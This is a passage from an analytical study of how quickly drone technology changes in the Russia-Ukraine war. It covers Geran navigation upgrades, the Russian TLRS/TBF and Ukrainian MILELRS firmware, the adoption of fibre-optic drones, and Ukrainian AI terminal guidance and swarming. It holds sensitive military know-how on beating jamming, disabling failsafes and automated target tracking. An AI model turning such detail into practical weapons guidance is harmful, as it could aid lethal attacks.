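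Those five months probably leave out most of the work. www1.ru (2024) reported that in November 2024 the Russian military commentator Evgeny Damantsev called for Gerans to compare the landscape with stored images because Ukraine was spoofing their satellite navigation. The change took nearly two years counted from then. The spoofing problem was known by then, but Damantsev was not announcing a project, and engineers may have started before or after he spoke.

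Once a drone has the camera and computer, some later changes need only new data. Russia uses Google's map imagery for the stored pictures, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* (Murdoch, 2026). Crews could presumably load pictures of a new route as they load the route itself, much as mechanics load a new mission data file into a fighter. They might need different pictures after heavy snow, and the camera could have nothing to match in darkness or cloud.

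Susanin guides the drone to a place a person has chosen and does not select targets, but reports may use "autonomous" for either navigation or target selection. Serhii Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that two zones of jamming over Kyiv stopped drones that relied on GPS and radio but that autonomous ones still got through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. His description would fit drones that navigate without outside signals but do not select targets.

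### Updating weapons at the factory

An air force keeps an F-35 for decades, so repeated updates to the same aircraft make sense, whereas a Geran may be used within a week of leaving the factory. Workers can fit a new antenna with little extra effort during assembly, while the drone is still open. Fitting it later is harder to justify for a single flight, because they would have to unpack the finished drone, replace the antenna, connect it to the navigation system and test the result.

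How quickly a factory change reaches combat depends on how many older weapons are in storage and which ones troops use first. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day, its factory builds 100 a day, and 2,000 are in storage. If troops use the oldest drones first, they start launching drones with a new antenna 20 days after the factory adds it, and every drone they launch from then on has one. If they use the newest first, they can launch drones with the new antenna almost immediately, but the 2,000 old ones remain in reserve.

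The supply of parts can matter more than the stock of drones. If the antenna maker in this example delivers only 25 new antennas a day, three-quarters of the drones still leave the factory with old ones. Using up the stored drones won't change that. Antenna production has to quadruple before nearly all drones have the new antenna.

Russia did not have enough Kometa anti-jam antennas in 2025, even for glide bombs, Beskrestnov said in *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026).

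Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* describes a glide-bomb kit that Ukrainians recovered in April 2025. Its 12-element Kometa antenna was stamped with that same month and the number 685. The matching dates suggest that the antenna went from production to use within a month. The numbering seemed to have restarted from zero for the new model. If so, the factory had already made hundreds.

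The same antennas reached cheaper weapons much later. The Gerbera is a foam drone that Russia uses as a decoy, a relay and a scout. Beskrestnov told RBC-Ukraine that Russia first launched Gerberas without protection against jamming, then gave them a type of Iranian four-element antenna it no longer considered good enough for Gerans. Gerberas with 12-element Kometas began to appear in May 2026, 13 months after the glide bomb got them. Beskrestnov took this as a sign that the factory had increased production. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November Russia had ordered, though not necessarily received, more than 100,000 Kometa modules.

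Russia also has two Geran factories, which have often used different antennas. The Izhevsk factory relied mainly on Kometas, while the Alabuga factory imported Chinese models. This reduces the damage from a shortage or a bad design at one supplier, but leaves several versions in use at once. An upgrade found in one wreck may take years to reach the other factory's drones, or may never reach them.

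The Americans had fewer opportunities to make changes this way because they were improving equipment that already existed in large numbers, including bombs, shells and the wing kits for the jammer-seeking JDAM. The CSIS researchers also point to American rules that require formal approval for changes to a weapon in service, while Russia accepts that some of the drones it launches are experiments. That is easier to accept with a Geran, which is uncrewed and relatively cheap, than with a shell that might explode in the gun firing it.

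A software-only change could avoid much of the wait for stock and parts, because Russian crews could load it with the Geran's route before launch. But the drone must already have the hardware the software needs. For example, a program that matches pictures of the ground is useless on an older Geran without a camera.

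## Control-link firmware on small attack drones

Russia makes most of its known changes to Geran drones at the factory, whereas soldiers near the front reprogram many FPV drones themselves. The main programs FPV drones run are free, their source code is public, and a technician needs little more than a laptop to replace them. FPV drones are therefore a good test of how fast weapon software can change when nobody has to wait for a ministry or a large manufacturer.

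### Betaflight and ExpressLRS

Most FPV drones on both sides use open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter. One such program, Betaflight, runs on the flight controller, the circuit board that steers the drone. A drone with four propellers can't stay level by itself, so the board reads its motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor. When the pilot pushes a stick forward, Betaflight calculates which motors to speed up. Flight-controller firmware also sets what the drone does if it loses the radio signal, as Prokhorov (2024) notes in *FPV UAV Firmware Review & Deployment*.

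ExpressLRS handles the control link and runs in both the pilot's handheld controller and the drone's receiver. The controller sends the positions of the pilot's sticks in short data packets, up to 1,000 times a second, according to the ExpressLRS developers. Both ends keep switching channels in the same order, which is called frequency hopping, so noise on one channel spoils only some of the packets.

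A strong enough jammer can still drown out the pilot's signal. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian school for drone operators, gives the example of a controller transmitting at 5 watts while a jammer near the drone transmits at 50. Moving the control link to an unusual frequency forces the jammer to spread its power over more of the radio spectrum. If it divides 50 watts evenly among ten bands, each gets only 5.

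The standard version of ExpressLRS offers only a fixed range of frequencies, in line with peacetime regulations. Its source code is public, so any competent programmer can remove that limit.

### Loading a new version by hand

In the International Legion of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*, a platoon commander says Ukrainian units have engineers who "test, modify, rework and reprogram" the FPV drones they receive. They sort each delivery by size and by the frequencies the drones use for control and video, so they know what work each drone needs.

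To change the firmware, a technician connects the flight controller to a laptop and installs the new version with a program called a configurator. If the control link is changing too, the receiver needs its own new file. ExpressLRS devices can also take updates over Wi-Fi. Somebody still has to unpack each drone, power it up and choose the right file for its model, whereas SpaceX can change every Starlink terminal at once.

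The pilot's controller may need updating as well. When the ExpressLRS developers released a test build of version 3.0, they told users to update both ends of the link. They also warned owners of one type of receiver not to update, because it worked only with version 2. An army that makes a similar change has to update its stored drones along with its controllers, or keep some controllers on the old version until it has used up the old drones.

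New firmware can also make a drone fly worse. The Ukrainian drone shop FPVUA warned in *Firmware is Like BIOS* (2025) that factories choose a version to suit a particular flight controller, and that later versions often perform worse on it. Engineers in the International Legion therefore fly the drones at a training ground before sending them to the front. They check range and carrying capacity and look for faults such as a propeller turning the wrong way, which makes a drone flip over on take-off and is much more dangerous once a munition is attached.

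Suppose a workshop has four technicians, and each needs 15 minutes to update and check a drone. Together they can do 128 in an eight-hour day, so a stock of 1,000 takes them about eight days. If they loaded a new version every two weeks, the work would take more than half their time. But they could start with the drones that pilots were about to fly, so the new version might reach combat on the day it came out, even though full coverage would take more than a week.

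### The Russian versions, TLRS and TBF

A Swedish master sergeant described the best-documented case in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences around the start of 2026. A Russian group that had first collected donations for army units started modifying ExpressLRS in 2024. That August, it named its program TLRS, reportedly short for "Totalitarian LRS", and numbered it 5.2. The tenth version followed almost a year later. The group also develops TBF, a modified Betaflight, and released TBF 7.7 on 16 December 2025.

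If the tenth version was number 10.0, the group went through about five whole version numbers in roughly 50 weeks, or one every ten weeks. It released updates more often, monthly or even every two weeks. The Swedish author thinks the group was getting constant reports from the front, because the group also knew which version still worked best in which area.

Ukrainian jamming differs from place to place, so a unit might deliberately keep an older version that works well against the jammers opposite it. This complicates any estimate of coverage. If only a third of a force's drones had the latest TLRS, the force could be badly behind, or it could be using the right version in each place.

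The frequent releases don't give a response time either, because the article doesn't date the problems they solved.

The group was also unusually persistent. By one count, there were at least 25 builds of drone software, apart from Ukrainian ones, and developers regularly updated only about four of them during 2025. A fast release schedule for one of those four is weak evidence of how quickly software changed on drones using the others.

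In March 2026, a Russian drone technician told the state news agency TASS that every Russian FPV drone now had domestic firmware in both its receiver and its flight controller (*All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*). One serviceman is unlikely to know what is on every drone, but his statement might be roughly true if he counts modified copies of Betaflight and ExpressLRS as domestic. Even then, the drones wouldn't necessarily all use the same program.

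Having so many versions creates extra work. By early April 2026, Russian developers and a unit called Hugin had built a new configurator meant to set up almost any drone with any version of the firmware, as www1.ru reported in *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026). They planned to share it on a website and in closed army groups, but delayed the finished tool's public release because TBF 8 was still unfinished, 109 days after TBF 7.7 came out. There may have been smaller updates in between, but a group that can release minor changes every two weeks may need several months for a major one.

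The group says it has stopped developing TLRS, though the Swedish author thinks Russian units probably still get it through the messaging app Telegram.

### Why the Russians disabled the motor cut-off

Ukrainian jamming crews had learned to imitate a Russian pilot's control signal. They could then stop the drone's motors in mid-air or turn the drone upside down so that it crashed. The TLRS developers claimed to have countered this with a new frequency-hopping method that made the stream of packets harder to fake.

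TLRS also changed what a drone does when it loses contact. When an ordinary receiver gets no signal from the pilot, it triggers a failsafe within seconds, and the motors usually stop. Users can instead set Betaflight to land the drone in a controlled way or fly it home by GPS. The failsafe protects bystanders in peacetime from a drone that nobody is steering, but in war it lets a jammer bring down an attack drone by blocking the pilot's signal for a few seconds. TLRS waited longer before triggering the failsafe and removed the ability to switch off the motors in flight.

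Removing the cut-off disabled genuine commands as well as false ones. Once a Russian pilot had armed the drone, which readies its motors to spin, the pilot couldn't turn them off either. Some people were injured. A crew might, for example, have been unable to stop the propellers of a drone that had tipped over at take-off.

The American wing that writes mission data files would at least ask a commander to accept the risk of an unfinished review. In the Russian case, a group of programmers that had started as a fundraiser built the danger into software that soldiers then downloaded. This saved time on testing and approval, but the crews suffered some of the consequences.

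TBF 7.7 later added a warning to the pilot when the drone receives a command to switch off its motors. A pilot who hasn't sent one then knows that the command is false and that a capable Ukrainian jamming crew is nearby. As far as the Swedish author knew, the Russians still couldn't match a Ukrainian function that helps the pilot work out the jammer's direction.

Other changes let pilots switch the video to a different frequency in flight to keep the picture visible. To protect the crew, pilots could also hide the picture near the launch point, so that an enemy who intercepted it wouldn't recognise the place. Ukrainian crews have a similar program, which they call a "curtain".

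It is hard to say how well the protection against false commands worked. The officer known as "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk about false reconnect commands that worked only for a time, but he didn't give the dates or the type of drone. His unit may have found a new weakness after the Russians closed an old one, or it may have been bringing down drones that never had TLRS.

### Ukraine's MILELRS and MILBETA

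Ukraine has its own modified versions, MILELRS for the control link and MILBETA for the flight controller. The writer Paul Schwennesen saw them in use at a Ukrainian drone strike unit's workshop in January 2026. They show the pilot in real time how badly an enemy is jamming the link, and they can change channels automatically or let the pilot choose new frequencies. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that they can also combine several receivers on one drone, so that it keeps responding if one loses the signal.

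He found that these systems had been remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. An enemy could in theory predict their frequency hopping and fake the signal, but Russian crews seemed better at flooding whole bands with noise. Much of his information came from the engineers who use and adapt the software, and who therefore tend to think well of it. Still, Ukrainian units were flying large numbers of radio-controlled drones in early 2026, which they would have been unlikely to do if Russia could reliably cut the link.

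Schwennesen gives no release dates for MILELRS or MILBETA, so his account doesn't show whether Ukrainian programmers worked faster than the makers of TLRS. Based on captured equipment and intercepted communications, he thinks Russia generally innovates more slowly and then produces proven ideas in large numbers. Updates every two weeks don't fit that description very well. One possible explanation is that informal groups of programmers change faster than Russian factories do.

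The engineers in the workshop wrote custom firmware and worked directly with private companies. This removes much of the delay between a soldier noticing a problem and someone fixing it, but a good fix may stay in one unit. Secret's soldiers, for instance, have to identify unfamiliar signals and test countermeasures on their own, then share what works with other units. A central office could distribute fixes more evenly but might take longer to learn of problems.

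### "Every eight weeks" and other claims

People often say that drone technology in Ukraine has to change every few weeks or every few months. These claims come from different years and describe different things.

| Period | Who gave it, and when | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to a month | Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, around the start of 2026 | The interval between updates from one Russian group |
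| Eight weeks | Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force, late 2023 | The time between one version of a product and the next |
| Two months | Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer, late 2023 | How long the drones in his presentation would stay useful |
| Several months | Maria Berlinska, head of a Ukrainian drone project, September 2026 | How quickly technology at the front as a whole can change |

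The eight-week figure comes from an electronic-warfare conference that Breaking Defense covered in *'They're also learning'* (2023). Crawford said that developers who release version 1.1 have eight weeks to produce version 1.2. The numbering suggests a modest improvement to an existing product. Kalinin, who is also a technology entrepreneur, told the same audience that whatever he showed them would be obsolete within two months. The article gives no data to support either figure.

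Kalinin's estimate makes more sense if it refers to the setup that gets a particular drone past the jammers. It can't be literally true of whole drones, because radio-controlled FPV drones of the same basic kind were still flying nearly three years later, though many of their frequencies and programs had changed.

Berlinska made her remark at a forum in Kyiv on 25 September 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. She was arguing that Ukraine should forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Such forecasts would be little use against a firmware update that takes two weeks, but they could help a ministry get factories to start making a new type of drone.

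The best check on these claims comes from the troops the drones target. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises the account of Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands a jamming company in Ukraine's 56th brigade. In early 2024, vehicle-mounted jammers worked well, and drivers reported seeing FPV drones drop in front of their pickups. By spring, the standard jamming module no longer covered all the frequencies the Russians were using. By summer, a crew needed four or five modules, and by autumn seven.

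That is roughly one more module a month between spring and autumn. Shutyi had no reason to exaggerate the skill of Russian programmers, but an officer asking for better equipment might stress how quickly the old equipment becomes inadequate. He also saw only his own part of the front. Judging by his dates, eight weeks is a believable estimate of how long a set of jammers stayed adequate in 2024. The pace was much slower earlier in the war. One of his unit's small Chinese-made drones survived for six months in 2022, when there was hardly any jamming near Donetsk.

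The Russians had begun spreading out their frequencies by spring 2024, several months before TLRS got its name. Earlier versions from the same group, other groups' firmware, or new radios may explain this.

Changing frequencies was also easier for the Russians than responding was for the Ukrainians. A Russian technician could sometimes move a drone to a new frequency by loading a file. Shutyi's company needed another piece of equipment to follow it. Seven 50-watt modules used more power than a pickup's generator could supply, so crews had to add large batteries, and infantry could barely carry a full set. A two-week software cycle can therefore force the other side to make hardware changes that take much longer.

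*Dynamic Frequency FPV Drone Jamming* (Snake Island Institute, 2025) says that FPV drones adapt quickly because they are modular, and that jamming has become "significantly more sophisticated in response".

### When drones needed new radios

Firmware can only use frequencies that the drone's radio can reach. A radio chip covers a limited range, and its antenna and amplifier usually work well over a narrower one. To use frequencies outside that range, a technician has to fit a new radio to the drone and give the pilot a matching transmitter. Firmware updates are still free, but the unit has to buy parts for every drone it flies.

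Video was an even bigger problem than control in early 2026. A jammer that fills the pilot's screen with static can spoil an attack even when the control link works perfectly, so better control-link firmware doesn't help against this kind of jamming. Ordinary analogue video is easy to detect and jam because it takes up a wide band and needs a fairly strong signal.

The Ukrainian engineers whom Schwennesen met dealt with this mainly through hardware. They used video transmitters on unusual frequencies, devices that hid the signal among satellite traffic, and relays. Digital video resists interference better, but it costs more and has a longer delay. Schwennesen compares a delay of 20 milliseconds with one of 100. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about half a metre in 20 milliseconds and nearly three metres in 100, which is enough to miss a moving vehicle.

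Software could also help a drone fly on without its pilot. The latest official version of Betaflight lets a drone hold its position and altitude, and Russian programmers were exploring similar functions when the Swedish author wrote. Another open-source program, iNAV, can fly a planned route, and it already had a "totalitarian" version as well. None of these functions selects a target, so a drone that holds its height after losing its pilot will keep going the way it was pointed, whatever is ahead.

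A drone would need to process its camera's images to recognise a tank, and the small processor on an ordinary flight controller is far too weak for that. Units that can spread new firmware within days therefore couldn't use a firmware update alone to make a standard FPV drone choose its own targets. They would first have to install a guidance computer.

### Replacing the radio with a cable

Russia countered jamming with fibre-optic drones, which needed hardly any new software. Each drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. The Kyiv Independent describes the fibre-optic drone as simply a modification of the standard FPV drone.

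Either side could have adopted fibre-optic drones much earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* says observers recorded occasional fibre-optic drones at the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, but active use began only in 2024. In August 2024, Russia was using a model called the KVN, or Prince Vandal. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, believes such drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region untenable over the next seven months. Shutyi's crews had at first dismissed them as expensive and clumsy, but he admitted that by early 2025 there was "nothing to counter them".

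Ukraine took months to produce its own in quantity, though it was copying an idea it could examine in captured drones.

| Date | Ukrainian fibre-optic drones |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Manufacturers demonstrate more than a dozen models |
| During 2025 | The defence ministry approves more than 80 models |
| July 2025 to about January 2026 | The armed forces receive 352,000 |
| By April 2026 | Deliveries for the year exceed 92 per cent of the 2025 total |
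| September 2026 | They make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses |

The Defense Post's *Ukraine Trials ‘Unjammable’ Fiber-Optic-Guided FPV Drones* (2025) describes the January demonstration, which came about five months after the KVN appeared in combat. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine have already adopted more than 80 fiber-optic* reports more than 80 approvals. But approving a design is much quicker than building enough drones.

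Former defence minister Denys Shmyhal put deliveries at 352,000 drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The figure excludes drones from volunteers and those that units obtained with points for confirmed strikes. Despite these deliveries, the head of drones in one National Guard brigade said the state directly supplied at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones his unit needed.

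Deliveries then sped up. The defence ministry's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. In less than four months of 2026, it supplied more than 92 per cent as many, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is at least 86,000 a month, nearly three times the 2025 average. The ministry had changed its contracts to cope with sharp swings in component prices, which had put supplies at risk.

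*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones rose from about a fifth of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70 per cent by September 2026. The Guard's progress is a reasonable guide to Ukraine's as a whole if it had no more access to these drones than other forces did, but units differ a great deal in how they get their drones. Reaching 70 per cent took 20 months from the January 2025 demonstration, and that is still well short of nearly complete coverage. In a similar period, the makers of TLRS could have released 20 to 40 updates.

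Russia may have gone further in some places. Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone operator said in May 2026 that 90 per cent of the drones Russians used for attacks in the Kharkiv combat area were fibre-optic. This is one soldier's estimate for one region, but together with the National Guard's figure it casts doubt on the Swedish author's expectation that radio-controlled FPV drones would still dominate the battlefield in 2026.

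The cable has drawbacks. The analyst Samuel Bendett said in CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia’s battlefields* that the spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. A Ukrainian operator complained about the time it takes to prepare one. Range was also a serious limit, but it has grown quickly. The operator in Kharkiv said Russian spools had gone from 20 or 30 km in 2025 to 50 km in 2026. Safronov (2026) reported in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company was selling 100 km reels in Russia by November, though a small drone may not be able to carry one along with a useful warhead.

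A broken fibre also leaves the pilot with no control. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online* that Ukrainian soldiers have tested a drone with both a fibre and a radio link, so that one can take over if the other fails. The radio link needs the same kind of firmware as before, and an enemy can jam it in the same way, but only after the fibre breaks.

Jamming is one of the strongest military arguments for letting drones choose their own targets, because a drone that can finish an attack alone doesn't need its pilot's signal. Fibre-optic drones weaken that argument because their pilots can watch the picture and steer over a cable until impact, with no new autonomy. Both armies have adopted them in very large numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that terminal guidance may be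 a cheaper answer to the same problem. But each fibre-optic drone still needs one person's full attention for the whole flight, so an army that is short of pilots has a reason to want autonomous target selection even where jamming no longer works.

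## Ukrainian drones delivered with guidance computers

When a drone is jammed, a fibre-optic cable lets the pilot keep control until impact, while a guidance computer finishes the attack after the pilot has lost control. Ukraine has added guidance computers to attack drones in growing numbers since 2025. They currently provide terminal guidance, but Auterion, a software company based in Virginia and Munich, promises that its computers will later let the same drones attack as a group, with no new parts.

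### From the pilot's switch to the impact

The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, makes TFL-1, a camera and small computer board that fit where an FPV drone's front camera normally goes. The company's module cost $50 to $100 in early 2025, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

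The pilot flies the drone to the target area as usual. When a truck appears in an enlarged part of the picture, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck, and the computer takes over flying. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another controls the drone's flight. A neural network keeps adjusting the square to fit the truck as it moves.

The computer steers by working out the truck's direction from its position in the camera's picture. Suppose the camera sees 90 degrees from side to side and its picture is 640 pixels wide. If the truck is 64 pixels left of centre, it lies about 11 degrees to the left, so the computer turns the drone that way and checks again in the next frame. The computer gets its picture directly from the camera, so jamming that fills the pilot's screen with static doesn't affect the steering.

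With the same camera, a six-metre truck seen from the side spans about four pixels at 500 metres and nearly 40 at 50 metres. The computer can follow a four-pixel image because the pilot has already identified it as a truck, perhaps with help from a reconnaissance drone. Software that had to identify the truck without the pilot would need to get closer or have a sharper camera, which is one reason autonomous target selection is harder than terminal guidance. CSIS reports that automatic recognition had reached an average range of one kilometre in combat, presumably with better cameras than this one.

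The pilot tries to lock on to the target before the jamming starts. Portable Russian jammers usually cover 200 to 300 metres around whatever they protect. TFL-1 can lock on from up to a kilometre away, according to 24 Канал's *В Україні кодифікували FPV-дрон "Колібрі 10 Advance" з ШІ-модулем TFL-1* (2026). At 100 km/h, a drone covers that kilometre in 36 seconds. Some jammers cover much wider areas. For these, the drone has a cruise mode that holds its course, height and speed without commands. The drone may then fly out the other side of the jammed area, where the pilot can regain contact and look for a target.

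The pilot can correct the aim until the link fails, but after that nobody can call off the attack. If an ambulance stops beside the truck when the drone is ten seconds away, the drone will hit the truck anyway.

VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian guidance system, comes with terminal guidance installed but locked. The pilot must enter a PIN before each mission to turn it on, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use the targeting. An army could put autonomous target selection behind a similar code.

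### How much guidance improves the odds

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that a reporter watched outside Kyiv. A pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash on the monitor and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself roughly the last 500 metres to the car. A company employee was driving the car, and NPR mentions no jamming or camouflage, so the test is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in combat.

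The best public estimates of success rates come from CSIS's interviews. Front-line operators said missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10–15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots manage 30–50 per cent. According to the study, the success rate rises with guidance from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

CSIS summarises this as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges it gives imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The benefit is much smaller for the best pilots, whose success rate rises from 30–50 per cent to 70–80 per cent, an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times. CSIS also reports that units need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate restated, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit.

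The Fourth Law claims that TFL-1 makes a drone four times more likely to hit, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026). In July 2026 the developers gave a range of two to four times, and 24 Канал noted that they had not explained how they tested this. CSIS's figures are independent of any one company but not of the industry, because many of the people it interviewed make drones or guidance systems. A hit may also do less damage than expected, because the software could usually get a drone to a tank but couldn't guarantee a strike on the tank's weakest point.

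Accounts from the front also suggest that guidance helps. A Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian FPV team in early 2025 was disillusioned by how easily jamming stopped its drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance then spread on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Singaporean research institute RSIS (2026) cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by drones with a range of 30 to 200 km. These drones use AI guidance, but the count doesn't show how many missed. It also doesn't show how many hits depended on the software, because some of the drones, such as the Hornet, also have a Starlink connection to their pilots.

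### What Ukraine ordered and what arrived

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, out of nearly two million it contracted for. Breaking Defense (2025) described these as the drones that definitely used such guidance, so the number may have been higher.

Under a 2025 Pentagon contract, Auterion was to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance computers by the end of that year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The computer, Skynode S, comes with a camera, a radio and Auterion's software. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the contract was ten times larger than the previous one, which implies an earlier order of about 3,300.

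In September 2025, Auterion (2025) said it was "currently shipping" more than 33,000 Skynodes to Ukraine, but it didn't say how many had arrived. Skynodes are guidance computers, which Ukrainian manufacturers still had to install in drones.

The next big order was for complete drones. On 13 July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall announced that they had begun delivering 50,000 Shrikes, a type of FPV drone, with Skynode S already on board (Auterion, 2026). Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* that workers in Germany combine the computers with the drones. Chiu (2026) reported in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that Germany had confirmed paying for them. The companies expected to finish deliveries over the following months but did not say how many drones they had handed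 over, so 50,000 is the size of the order rather than the number at the front.

Ukraine also approved more drones with TFL-1 that month. One was a night version of The Fourth Law's own Lupynis drone with a thermal camera, 24 Канал reported on 17 July. Another was the Kolibri 10 Advance, a joint project with the drone maker TAF Industries. The companies had started work on it in the spring, so they needed between about six weeks and four and a half months to combine the module with the drone and get it approved. Approval allows the armed forces to use a drone and the state to buy it, but doesn't mean that any have been delivered.

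The largest figure is the hardest to interpret because it includes drones that have only a camera. In December 2026 The Fourth Law announced a merger with Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two companies' cameras and autonomy modules were on "hundreds of thousands" of combat drones, but the number with guidance could be far lower. The companies also said that more than 70 Ukrainian units used their autonomy systems, which doesn't show how many systems were in use, since a unit might use ten a month or a thousand.

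### A small share of Ukraine's drones

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making drones at a rate of 10 million a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The figure presumably covers drones of every type.

Estimates for 2025 cover only FPV drones, and they disagree. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million a year. ISW puts the total closer to three million. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million a year. This fits the lower estimate better, unless a large number of drones went into storage.

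State purchases have grown quickly since then. On 11 October 2026 the defence ministry said its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had ordered 5.5 times as many (Powers 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The headline misstates this as a 370 per cent jump in production. An increase to 3.7 times the earlier level is a rise of 270 per cent, and the figure counts deliveries to one agency, which can grow faster than production if the state starts buying drones that volunteers used to pay for.

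| Year | Drones or computers with guidance | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 drones, purchases begun | Nearly 2 million drones on contract | About 0.5% |
| 2025 | 33,000 Skynodes, ordered | 3 to 4.5 million FPV drones made | 0.7 to 1.1% |
| 2026 | 50,000 Shrikes, deliveries begun in July | 10 million drones a year | 0.5% |

The last two rows are based on Auterion delivering everything on time. They also exclude TFL-1, VGI-9 and every other system, so the true share could be several times higher. Even if 900,000 drones had received a TFL-1 in a single year, they would be only 9 per cent of 10 million. Drones with guidance computers are probably still a minority in Ukraine, though they may be common in particular units.

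At the 2025 rate, Ukrainian forces would use up an order of 50,000 drones in about a week. To keep guidance computers on most of its drones, Ukraine would have to build them into nearly every new one.

The supply of parts seems to limit how many drones are delivered with guidance computers more than the price does. Chiu reports that a basic Shrike costs $400, so a $50 to $100 module would raise the price by an eighth to a quarter. However, The Fourth Law and Odd Systems said the main reason for their merger was that demand exceeded their production capacity. A spokeswoman told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components was critical, and the companies' project to make thermal sensors in Europe and the United States won't deliver its first products until 2027. Many units also rely on fibre-optic drones, which don't need a guidance computer.

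### Swarming as a later update

In July 2026 the Shrikes came with only terminal guidance. Auterion said Skynode S would also let them gain the ability to swarm "through a future software update", without changes to the airframe or additional hardware. It didn't name the software, but presumably meant Nemyx, which it had launched in September 2025.

Nemyx is an app for Auterion's operating system that coordinates several drones, including drones from different manufacturers. If a unit sent six drones against two tanks, six pilots would have to agree on who attacks which tank, and too many might go for the same one. Coordinating software could assign three drones to each tank and make them arrive together. Auterion's launch video showed a swarm attacking two tank targets at once, with several drones striking each.

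A live-fire test followed on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida. According to Auterion, as reported in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026), one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. The test shows that one person can direct several armed drones with this software, but three drones make a very small swarm, and Rozouvan does not mention any jamming.

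Jamming could be a serious problem for swarms, because drones that coordinate during an attack have to exchange data. A single drone with terminal guidance can finish its attack without a radio link. Skynode S has a radio and a computer, so it is plausible that swarming needs no new hardware. It is less certain that the radio would keep working near Russian jammers or that the computer could handle a large group, and if either were too weak, the drones would need new parts. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming was still at the stage of small experiments, and expected true swarms to need substantial advances in algorithms, communications and real-time decision-making.

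A person can choose a swarm's targets. The operator in Florida may have picked all three and left the software to guide the drones. But Meier has said that Auterion's system "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". That could mean it ranks targets for a person to approve, or decides which ones to attack. If an operator authorises an attack on "the vehicles in that field" and the software picks three of the eight vehicles there, the software is still selecting targets autonomously. It's unclear from Auterion's announcements how specific the operator's approval has to be.

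It is also unclear whether any drone at the front has received Nemyx. In September 2025 Auterion said all the Skynodes it was shipping could take the upgrade and that it would work with local partners to introduce it in Ukraine. In April 2026 a company representative told Rozouvan that thousands of drones it planned to build for Ukraine with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix would be able to use it. In July swarming on the Shrikes was still to come. Auterion did not say in any of these statements that a drone in Ukrainian service had the software, though some may have received it without an announcement or since July.

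These dates suggest that a new function can take a long time to arrive even when it is easy to install. Ten months after launching Nemyx, Auterion was delivering new drones that still needed a future update to swarm. If Ukrainian units used up the Skynodes of 2025 as quickly as they do other FPV drones, most of those computers may have been destroyed before they could run swarm software.

### How often the guidance software changes

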